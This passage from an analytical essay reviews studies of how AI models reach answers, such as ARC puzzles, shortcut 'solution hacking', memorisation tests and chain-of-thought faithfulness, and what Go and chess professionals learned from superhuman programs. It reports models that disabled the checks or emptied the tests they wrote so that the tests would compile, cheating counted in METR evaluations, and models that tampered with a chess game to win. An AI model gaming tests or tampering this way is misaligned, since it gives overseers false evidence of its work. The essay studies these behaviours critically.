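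A stated rule may not be the rule the model used. In over 90% of the cases the team checked, the grid agreed with the rule, which is some evidence that they are connected. But Claude's rule and the intended rule give the same answer in the middle-colour puzzle, so agreement there can't show which rule produced the answer. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a model may not have one settled way of solving a given puzzle.

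As a more direct test, the team replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the original ARC puzzles to a later model, GPT-5.2. Over two runs, its scores on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the digits. This was a preliminary test of one model, and unusual symbols may simply make a grid harder to read. Even so, the model kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of those right answers probably didn't depend on the digits.

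When the puzzles were presented as images instead of text, the scores understated what the models had understood. o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested whether models apply a rule consistently, using 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight openly available reasoning models tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

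If the model either found the rule or didn't, and never made a mistake applying it, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual figure lies between the two. Some puzzles were easier than others, and in many the model had a method that worked on some grids but not the rest. That method could be a partial rule or the right rule applied with mistakes, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

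Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for puzzles that use the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, with their activity for puzzles that use different ones. In the Qwen layer with the clearest effect, activity was more similar for puzzles with the same operation 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore represents something more general than the look of the grids. The researchers didn't alter this activity to see whether the answers changed, so they can't say whether the model uses it to solve the puzzles.

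### Shortcuts to correct science answers

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a similar problem, which they call "solution hacking", in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A model hacks a solution when it gets the right answer but, at an essential step, searches, guesses or relies on memory instead of doing the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They don't count a method as a hack just because it differs from the official solution.

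Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists. A panel of three language models then judged each solution. The table gives results for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Ordinary score | Share of right answers flagged as shortcuts | Score without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
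| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest ordinary score but comes third once the flagged answers are removed. Models also took more shortcuts on harder problems. For the strongest current model in each family, the judges flagged 2.2% of all solutions on textbook problems, 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. In chemistry, a typical shortcut was to recall a likely compound and check that it fitted the data, without ruling out other compounds. One model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", before proposing an answer and checking it.

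Some flagged solutions are sound. In the paper's main example, a problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues object that the model only checked a candidate against the given product, but that check is enough to prove the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The solution is therefore sound, even though the model avoided the number theory that the examiner had in mind. The guess at a compound is not sound, because another compound might fit the data equally well.

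This difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs the six primes, but someone who wants to predict how the model will do on a problem that can't be solved by searching a small range should give the answer less weight as evidence.

The percentages also depend on the judges. Compared with expert labels for 300 solutions, the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues describe all their figures as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. Experts classed 35% of the solutions in that sample as shortcuts, but with these error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when the true share is above about 30%. If the true share were 10%, the judges would flag about 21% of solutions, the same share they flagged among the right answers of another model, Claude Opus 4.7.

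The error rates probably vary, since the judges flagged very few textbook solutions. The voting rule also favours some models over others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is one of the three judges and doesn't vote on its own work, so both other judges must agree to flag one of its solutions, whereas any two of the three can flag a solution by GPT-5.5.

Ren and colleagues then told the three judging models not to use shortcuts and let them decline a problem they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, the average score fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The score without flagged answers fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost points had therefore come from answers the judges considered shortcuts, and the models mostly couldn't replace them with proper derivations. But on the competition mathematics problems, one version of the instruction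 raised the score without flagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had apparently been taking shortcuts on some problems they could solve properly.

Smaller models may be more likely to reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyses 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of their right answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. These percentages depend on the chosen cut-off, and longer reasoning has more room for mistakes, including ones that don't affect the answer.

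### Replacing the right option

A model that has seen a multiple-choice question in training may recognise the answer without solving the problem. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) makes this harder by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice. The model can no longer pick the familiar answer, so it has to reject all the remaining options.

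They tried this on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, and on 950 university entrance questions that had never been published. On MMLU in English, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 66% to 9%. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. The larger loss on MMLU is consistent with the models having memorised some of its questions.

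Memorisation can't be the whole explanation. A model guessing at random among four options would score about 25%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, so it must have been avoiding "None of the other answers". The researchers suggest it did so because this option often appears in real exams but is seldom right. Part of the drop therefore reflects the model's tendency to avoid that phrase. Researchers could estimate that part by replacing a wrong option with the phrase and counting how often the model chooses it.

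The changed question is also harder for an honest solver. A student who half remembers the right answer can often recognise it in a list, which shows real but partial knowledge. To choose "none", the student has to be confident that every other option is wrong.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to 100 medical exam questions. They had a clinician check each one and kept the 68 for which "none" was the correct answer. All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The sample is small, but the clinician's check makes it unlikely that faulty questions caused the drop.

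DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the medical test, lost the least. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) reports the same pattern across 16 models. Recent models trained for reasoning fell much less, while size did not reliably predict how far a model fell. In 2025, the same researchers had treated smaller drops on translated questions as a sign that models remembered the originals, but they now describe the differences between languages as minimal.

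All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. The results are good evidence that the older models relied heavily on recognising answers, but the trend among them suggests that their successors would lose less.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Programming offers another way to test for memory because companies keep some of their code private. *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) compared LevelDB with SAP HANA. LevelDB is an open-source database, so its code and tests are almost certainly in the models' training data. SAP HANA is a commercial database whose code isn't public.

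Four models wrote tests for each program, meaning short pieces of code that check whether the program works. The researchers planted small faults in the program, such as a "less than" changed to "greater than", and measured the share that the tests caught, which they call the mutation score. On LevelDB, all four models scored 100%, while the full set of tests written by people scored 52.8%. On SAP HANA, the best model, GPT-5, scored 10.3% when given only the source code, while a reduced set of human tests scored 30.4%.

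At least one of the LevelDB tests was nearly a copy of the original. The original puts two files into a list and expects a count of two, whereas the model's version puts in one and expects one. The model changed the expected result to fit the new set-up, which takes more than recall.

The two programs also differ in more than familiarity. The SAP HANA component had 70,678 lines of code, while LevelDB had 21,207. The researchers also ran each test only twice. When they gave the models the files that the SAP HANA code depends on, GPT-5's score rose from 10.3% to 25.1%, so much of its difficulty had come from missing information that a human programmer would also need. The perfect scores on LevelDB are odd as well. One model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 100% with tests that ran only 63% of the program's lines and could not have caught a fault in the rest. All the faults counted must therefore have been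 in the lines its tests ran.

The clearest shortcut appeared when a test wouldn't compile, meaning that the computer couldn't turn it into a working program. Bekmyradov and colleagues sent the error message back to the model up to ten times, and GPT-5 eventually got up to 99% of its SAP HANA tests to compile. But as the attempts went on, the models increasingly disabled the lines that did the checking or emptied the tests, and an empty test compiles but catches no faults. The number of tests that compiled would have shown steady improvement on its own. The researchers found the problem because they also read the tests and measured how many faults the tests caught.

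It is hard to separate familiarity from difficulty on new benchmarks in general. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On 27 of them, a model from at least one of the three companies had already scored 80% or higher, and most of the other 25 had appeared in 2025. Models often score lower on a new benchmark than on the one it replaces. The new questions may be harder, or the old scores may have been too high because the questions had leaked into the training data, and the scores alone don't show which.

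### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on gradually larger versions of the same puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, so a system that has learned it should be able to solve larger puzzles too. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size they showed what the paper calls a "complete accuracy collapse". Giving them the method in the prompt made little difference.

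Critics of the design pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them. The Tower of Hanoi also needs 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, so the answers soon become very long, and a model may reach its output limit before it finishes.

A model is more likely to make a mistake in a longer answer, even when the answer fits within its output limit. Suppose a model knows the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and gets each move right 99% of the time. With five discs, the solution takes 31 moves, and the model finishes without an error 73% of the time. With eight discs, it takes 255 moves, and the model succeeds about 8% of the time. With ten, it almost never succeeds. Its accuracy collapses even though it uses the same method throughout. This is still a weakness. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University published results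 similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 replication of parts of the test, supports the complaint about the river puzzles. Once every puzzle had a solution, the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But the paper also reports that models still failed at around eight discs even when they could give their moves in stages, so a lack of room to write out the moves can't fully explain those failures.

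Bubeck goes further than the critics of the design and calls the Apple results "wrong". He blames a quirk in how developers trained an earlier generation of models. He told Quanta Magazine that the problem has been gone since GPT-5.5 and that he would like to see the results revisited. The 2025 replication came before GPT-5.5, so it can't be used to test his claim. He may well be right, given how much the models have improved, but he works for the company that sells them and gave no figures in the interview.

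A perfect score on larger puzzles wouldn't settle the dispute about how models solve them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks Apple found the limit of the models' training, beyond which they could no longer follow the steps. He thinks newer models have extended that limit unevenly, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm. He and Bubeck would both expect GPT-5.5 to solve larger puzzles than its predecessors. They would disagree about how it would do on puzzles far larger than any in its training, so a rerun would be most useful at those sizes.

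### What else goes into a score

A score depends on the model, its software, its tools and the scoring rules. In the ConceptARC study, o3 solved 5.6% of the image puzzles without tools and 29.2% when it could write and run code. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both point out that ordinary software often guides today's reasoning models and checks their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

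A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to a test and controls what it sees and keeps. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. Both scores measure the model and harness together, just as AlphaGo Zero's rating measured its network and search together.

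Scoring rules matter most when a model cheats. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers leave those tasks out. Some language models told to beat a chess engine have also cheated, by tampering with the game instead of outplaying their opponent.

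### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Reading a model's chain of thought can show how it reached an answer only if the text is related to the computation that produced the answer. Some people hope to supervise AI systems this way.

Kambhampati's laboratory tested this in 2025 by replacing a model's correct reasoning traces (its written steps) with incorrect or irrelevant ones. The model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. The laboratory also trained a model only on correct traces, and that model sometimes wrote invalid steps but still reached the right solution. A year earlier, researchers at New York University had shown that strings of dots could replace a chain of thought. Kambhampati suspects that the reasoning text helps the model retrieve a suitable answer from what it has learned, whether or not the words make sense, much as people mumble to themselves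 to jog their memory.

These experiments show that a model can benefit from extra text without using its meaning, but not that this is what usually happens when a large model solves a hard problem. The experiments used one formal task, and a model that has learned to work with dots may not behave like one that has learned to write out mathematics.

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open reasoning models on mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely affected performance. This is strong evidence against treating every step as part of how the model reached its answer, but the other 40% to 70% of steps had more than a minimal effect. A step can also be part of real reasoning and have no effect when removed, such as the second addition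 when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total.

Some evidence suggests, however, that models' answers do follow from their written reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment with a graduate economics exam, in which some versions of the questions included a red herring, a misleading detail that pointed to the wrong economic mechanism. The red herrings sharply reduced both the models' accuracy and the share of answers with correct reasoning. Yet the final answer still followed from the written reasoning in 84.6% of cases, compared with 85.9% without the red herring. The models' written reasoning went wrong before their answers did, or at least along with them, and the models usually gave the answer that the faulty reasoning supported.

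This fits both the idea that the text produces the answer and the idea that the red herring changes the answer directly and the model then writes a matching argument. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that slightly supports the first idea. When they disrupted Claude's internal steps in mathematics, writing the steps out partly protected its performance, which should not have happened if the model only added text to answers it had already reached.

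The effect of the written steps probably varies with the problem. A model can answer an easy question without writing out steps. A long calculation may require more computation than the model can do internally before it writes each word, and then it has to store intermediate results in the text. This would explain why some steps matter a great deal and others hardly at all.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing it, much as they swapped activity between squares in the chess networks. Suppose a problem asks for 17 × 24 + 5, and the model has written that 17 × 24 is 408. A researcher changes this to 418 and lets the model continue. If it answers 423, it has used the written number. If it answers 413 without remarking on the error, it got the product some other way. Repeating this across many hard problems would show how often the model relies on its written steps.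 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their leading models, so they would have to run the test themselves or give outsiders access.

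## What human experts have learned from superhuman programs

Game programs don't output any reasoning, but professionals have studied their moves for about ten years. The players' moves have improved, at least early in the game, which suggests they learned something from the programs. It is harder to tell whether they learned how the programs find those moves.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it pressed down on one of Lee's stones from the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players were taught to make such a move on the fourth line, because on the fifth it lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. One commentator on the English broadcast called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said it was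 not a human move and called it beautiful. According to 세계일보's tenth-anniversary article *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, people in Korea came to call it a "divine move", and it deepened the gloom over Lee's defeat.

Players now usually explain the move as a trade. AlphaGo gave up some territory on the right side and gained influence over the centre (strength that faces open parts of the board). Professionals had made trades like this for centuries, so on this explanation they had only misjudged how much territory the influence was worth.

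Go players concluded from the board position, not from the program's computations, that move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol gave it influence over the centre. David Silver of DeepMind said after the match that AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games, had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo still chose it because the continuations its search examined had good evaluations. "Influence over the centre" may be a fair summary of those evaluations. But a teacher who saw an amateur play the move in 2015 would probably have corrected it, whereas players in 2016 knew that it came from a program that was winning and so had a strong incentive to look for its merits.

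### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues used probes to find concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that players already had names for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that players didn't have and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

They began with positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play and rejected another as worse. They ran the positions along both lines through the network and saved its internal activity, z, at each step t. Then they looked for a list of weights, v, such that

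v·z(chosen line, t) ≥ v·z(rejected line, t) at every step t

Many lists can satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which sets most of the weights to zero. The result, called a concept vector, works like the weights of a probe, except that nobody has to name the concept beforehand. At this stage the researchers know only that it scores the lines AlphaZero chose at least as high as the ones it rejected.

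Such a vector may reflect only an accident of one position, so the researchers checked whether the concept was teachable. They collected other positions where the concept applied and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the full version's moves. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on examples it had not seen.

A further filter was for novelty. The researchers compared the network's activity on human games with its activity on games AlphaZero had played against itself. In each set, the activity varies mainly along certain directions. They tried to rebuild v from the same number of main directions in each set, and calculated

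novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

In a made-up example, v has three numbers, (0.6, 0.8, 0). Activity on human games varies mainly in the first and third numbers, while activity on AlphaZero's games varies mainly in the first and second. The human directions can therefore rebuild only (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's directions rebuild v with no error, so the novelty score is 0.64 and the concept passes.

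This filter measures what is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, not what grandmasters know, so an idea that every grandmaster understands but seldom gets to use might pass.

To learn the concepts, the grandmasters first solved puzzles built around them, then went through AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzle counts in the table are the smallest plausible ones that fit the published percentages.

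| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved, if the counts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

All four players improved, though the fourth did so by only one puzzle. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would improve one time in 16. On these counts, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52, and luck alone would produce a gain at least that large about one time in fifty.

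The largest gain also came from the player who started at zero, the lowest possible score, and the smallest came from the player who started highest. Luck tends to produce this pattern too, because a more ordinary result usually follows an unusually bad one.

The puzzles in the last phase had to be new, but they may also have been easier than the earlier ones. A grandmaster who had just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may also have learned only to expect odd-looking moves. The study had no control group to test this. A second group could have studied solutions for unrelated concepts and taken the same final test, which would have shown whether the particular concepts mattered. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so a player who found an equally good alternative got no credit.

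Schut and colleagues describe one case in which a human expert understood a concept and another in which an expert did not. Both concepts had passed the filters, so people cannot always learn an idea that one network can learn from another's examples.

According to the summary of the journal version, reproduced in *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), the method extracts "machine-unique knowledge" that grandmasters can learn. These scores do not support so strong a claim. The grandmasters saw moves, not the vector, and could have found AlphaZero's next move for reasons unrelated to the vector. A more direct test would be to ask them to sort new positions by whether the concept applied, then compare their answers with the scores from v.

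### Whether Go professionals play better

The Go evidence is much larger, though it comes from watching players and not from an experiment. Shin and colleagues scored their 5.8 million professional moves, from games played between 1950 and 2021, with KataGo, a superhuman open-source program. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position, and the researchers calculated

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

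with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo gives its own move a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move 52%, the quality is 97.

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their data. Before the programs, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, which left the new ones about 0.09 points behind. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

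A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move would raise the player's chance of winning by 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

Players could achieve some of this by memorising the program's recommendations, but tests by Shin and colleagues show that memorisation doesn't explain all of it. About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. So did the quality of replies to an opponent who had just left the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence should run out. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before 2016, so that moves a program had already played would not count as new. Players' new moves still came earlier in the game than they used to.

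These tests are good at ruling out exact copying but less good at ruling out looser kinds. A player who half remembers the program's move and plays a similar one will not match KataGo's choice but will still score better than before. A professional can also prepare replies to common deviations before a game.

One plausible explanation, which an online commenter suggested, is that seeing many of a program's sequences, including the refutations of tempting alternatives, could train a player's pattern recognition. The player would improve without learning any rule that the program follows.

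If professionals had come to understand the game better, their middle game should have improved too. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves, because human learning from programs seemed to be concentrated there, and they report gains up to about move 50. A commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a post about cheating and learning in Go, claims that play after move 60 has not improved at all. Another replies that the opening may just be where people can learn the most from the programs. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, interprets the data of Shin and colleagues as showing a minimal effect on human performance. That could well be right for whole games, but it seems too dismissive of the opening, where play clearly changed after 2016.

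Scoring professionals' moves with KataGo is also a problem, because many of them study with it. If KataGo overrates some kind of position, players who have learned to overrate it too will appear to have improved.

### Fewer openings

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They counted standard patterns, or *joseki*, which they define as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. Players had refined these patterns over centuries so that neither side came out ahead.

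After the first strong program became public in February 2017, players quickly stopped using their old favourite patterns. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, and its share rose to 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8–13% of play for about 15 years, rose to as much as 37%.

The researchers also used a concentration index, which adds up the squares of each pattern's share. As professionals' openings became more uniform, the index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. This is roughly equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns (200 × 0.005² = 0.005) to 20 (20 × 0.05² = 0.05).

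The change was greater among the best players. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals played and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth played. Choi and colleagues argue that programs recommend moves without explaining them, so only a very strong player can see why a recommendation is good and how to follow it up.

That explanation is reasonable, but the study measures which patterns players adopted, not how much stronger they became. The best professionals may also memorise more, or face opponents who punish an outdated opening more severely. Players spent less time than before on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, where they could no longer rely on preparation. We would expect this of players who had learned the openings at home, whether or not they understood them.

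### What the players say

Professionals' accounts are mixed. *MIT Technology Review* reported from Seoul in February 2026 that players were training to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as possible instead of developing their own strategic ideas, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, told the magazine that he had learned Go as an art. Live in the Future quotes him as saying, "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

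Players have also learned about each other from the programs. One professional quoted by smatovic (2026) in *Article*, a forum thread about the report, used a program to study leading male players' games and found that the men made mistakes and that their moves weren't always brilliant. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* adds that women, long excluded from elite male training circles, have used the programs to catch up, and that several have now reached the finals of major international tournaments.

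Digital Watch also reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, agrees with a program on over 37% of his moves. This is a weak measure of copying, because players were choosing some of the same moves as KataGo decades before it existed. In the data of Shin and colleagues, which go back to 1950, the rate for professionals in general was about 40% over the first 60 moves. Measuring how much a player copies would require comparing the player's agreement with that of similar players who had never seen a program.

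Statements about not understanding the moves are more useful. The same Korean article that recalled the "divine move" reports that people still find many of the programs' moves hard to understand exactly. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's professional Go body, told the newspaper that players often leave a program's sequence when they can no longer follow it, and that fights in the centre frequently begin at that point. If players had learned the reasons along with the moves, they would have less trouble continuing.

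Shin Jin-seo distinguishes memorising a program's moves from understanding them in an interview with 서울신문, *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026). He says that leading players have memorised most of the "blue spots", the moves a program rates best, but he thinks the players who succeed are those who work through these moves and make them their own. Lee Chang-ho, a former world champion, gives similar advice in 세계일보's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026), where he recommends thinking about why the program's move came up instead of just following it. Players have to work out the reason themselves because the program doesn't explain its moves.

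### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo. He began each game with two extra stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points. In practice, he had never beaten even a weaker, faster version with the same handicap. He said in an interview that winning on even terms would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal.

In the first game, KataGo played an early move that Shin Jin-seo had not seen before, and he lost. In the second, he followed a long opening sequence, of a type that programs introduced, for more than 50 moves without an error. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that this settled a quarter of the board. He couldn't have memorised the rest of the game. He later chose to cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, won the fight that followed, and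 finished 4.5 points ahead.

He had noticed that KataGo always played the move it rated best, so he planned to defend and exploit that predictability. He says this worked properly only in the third game. His knowledge of KataGo's behavior helped him win, but he gained it by playing against the program and could have done so without knowing whether it used a neural network.

People with long experience of a program can also miss large faults in it. KataGo used to misjudge the safety of some ring-shaped groups of stones so badly that it could lose them. Professionals who studied with it every day don't seem to have noticed. Researchers exposed the fault in 2022 by training another program to beat KataGo, and one of them, an amateur player, then learned to exploit the fault himself.

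### What a person adds in correspondence chess

Go professionals have to play from memory and judgement once a game begins, but the international correspondence chess federation lets its players use engines during the game. These players typically have 50 days for every ten moves, so they can run Stockfish on a position for days and, if they disagree with its choice, test an alternative.

Nearly all games between leading players who use engines now end in draws. If human understanding still added much to an engine, the players with the most of it should win regularly, so the draws could mean that people add nothing. But a patient player with a good engine may nearly always be able to hold a draw, in which case even a real human contribution would seldom change the result.

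Strong players who use engines still choose openings that avoid early simplification and decide which lines to spend more days computing. They also look for fortresses, positions in which one side has more material but no way to break through. A person may see that no plan makes progress, however long the game lasts, while an engine may keep scoring the position as a large advantage because every line it searches leaves the extra material on the board. To take advantage of this error, the player needs to know something about how engines work.

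A 2005 online tournament suggests that skill at guiding chess programs can matter more than chess strength. People and programs could team up, and two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov later credited their win to this skill. Engines were far weaker then, though, so people had more to correct.

A fairer modern test would pit a person using an engine against the same engine alone, with the same hardware and number of days for both sides. The games should start from slightly unbalanced positions, as they often do in engine tournaments, so that fewer end in draws. If the person's side scored no better over a few hundred games, it would be hard to argue that the person was contributing.

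### Fewer mistakes, or different reasons

Superhuman programs may play much as people do but more consistently. AlphaZero's network represents king safety and mobility. Players can describe Move 37 with the old ideas of territory and influence, and professionals often choose KataGo's move unaided. Consistency alone could explain a large difference in strength. A player who makes a serious mistake on one move in 50 will get through only 13% of 100-move stretches without one. For a player with the same ideas who makes a serious mistake on one move in 1,000, the figure is 90%.

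Greater consistency does not easily explain the change in openings. The old *joseki* were deliberate choices that professionals had analysed at leisure, agreed on and taught, yet professionals dropped many of them within a few years. Being more consistent would have led them to play the old patterns more accurately rather than abandon them. The programs must have valued some of the resulting positions differently, even if they took the same features into account.

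Alternatively, experts may supply their own reasons for moves that the programs found in some other way. This fits the history of Move 37 and the experience of players who can follow a recommended sequence only up to a point. Such reasons can still help people choose well in new positions, even if nothing like them occurs in the program, and this may explain why professionals improved on moves where they disagreed with KataGo.

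The second reading is the safer account of how programs find their moves, because nearly all of the experts' evidence consists of moves and evaluations. Programs and humans may still share some considerations. The results of Schut and colleagues hint that others have no human counterpart, but four players and a gain of about 11 puzzles, with no control group, are not enough to establish that.

Players' predictions would be better evidence than their later explanations. Suppose a professional says that a program's move works because of a friendly stone on the far side of the board. Researchers could make one version of the position without that stone and others without stones the professional considers irrelevant. Before seeing the program's choices, the professional would predict in which versions it will switch to another move. For comparison, equally strong players who had seen only the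 original move would answer the same question.

If the professionals who gave reasons did clearly better, their reasons would capture what the program's choice depends on. Researchers could then test whether the program uses the distant stone directly or reaches the same choice in some other way. They could do this by altering the network's activity for that stone, as researchers have done with pieces in chess networks.

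## Whether people can check explanations and advice from a stronger player

Go professionals have had to work out their own reasons for a program's moves. A stronger player or a language model can also supply reasons, and the listener has to judge how good they are. An explanation can persuade people, help them predict which moves are good, or describe the process that chose the move, and it can do any one of these without the others.

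Suppose an engine recommends a pawn push, and a coach tells a student that the push takes squares away from the enemy knight. The student finds this convincing, and will choose better moves in later games if restricting a knight is usually a good idea. But the engine may have chosen the push because it wins a rook 15 moves later, which has nothing to do with the coach's reason. A printout of every position the engine searched would describe its process exactly, but no student would learn anything from it.

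### A test for explanations

Press and Golubev built a test of whether an explanation helps tell good positions from bad ones. They took 100 master-game positions in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and another move loses it. Stockfish then continued the game after each move along several plausible lines. They labeled positions after the better move "positives" if the advantage remained, and positions after the weaker move "negatives".

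A language model received four positive and four negative examples and had to propose a motif, a short piece of code that returns true or false for any position. A good motif returns true for the positives and false for the negatives.

The two groups also differ in many irrelevant ways. In one example, the better move is a pawn capture on d4 and the weaker one is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the negatives, but it does little to explain why one group is better.

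To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev added "nearby negatives". They followed the better move down a good line, then had the player with the advantage lose it by making a weaker move near the end. The resulting position still looks much like a positive because all the earlier moves are the same. Black still has a pawn on d6, so the motif is still true even though the advantage is gone.

They then tested each motif on eight new positions from each group:

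generalization score = lowest of (accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

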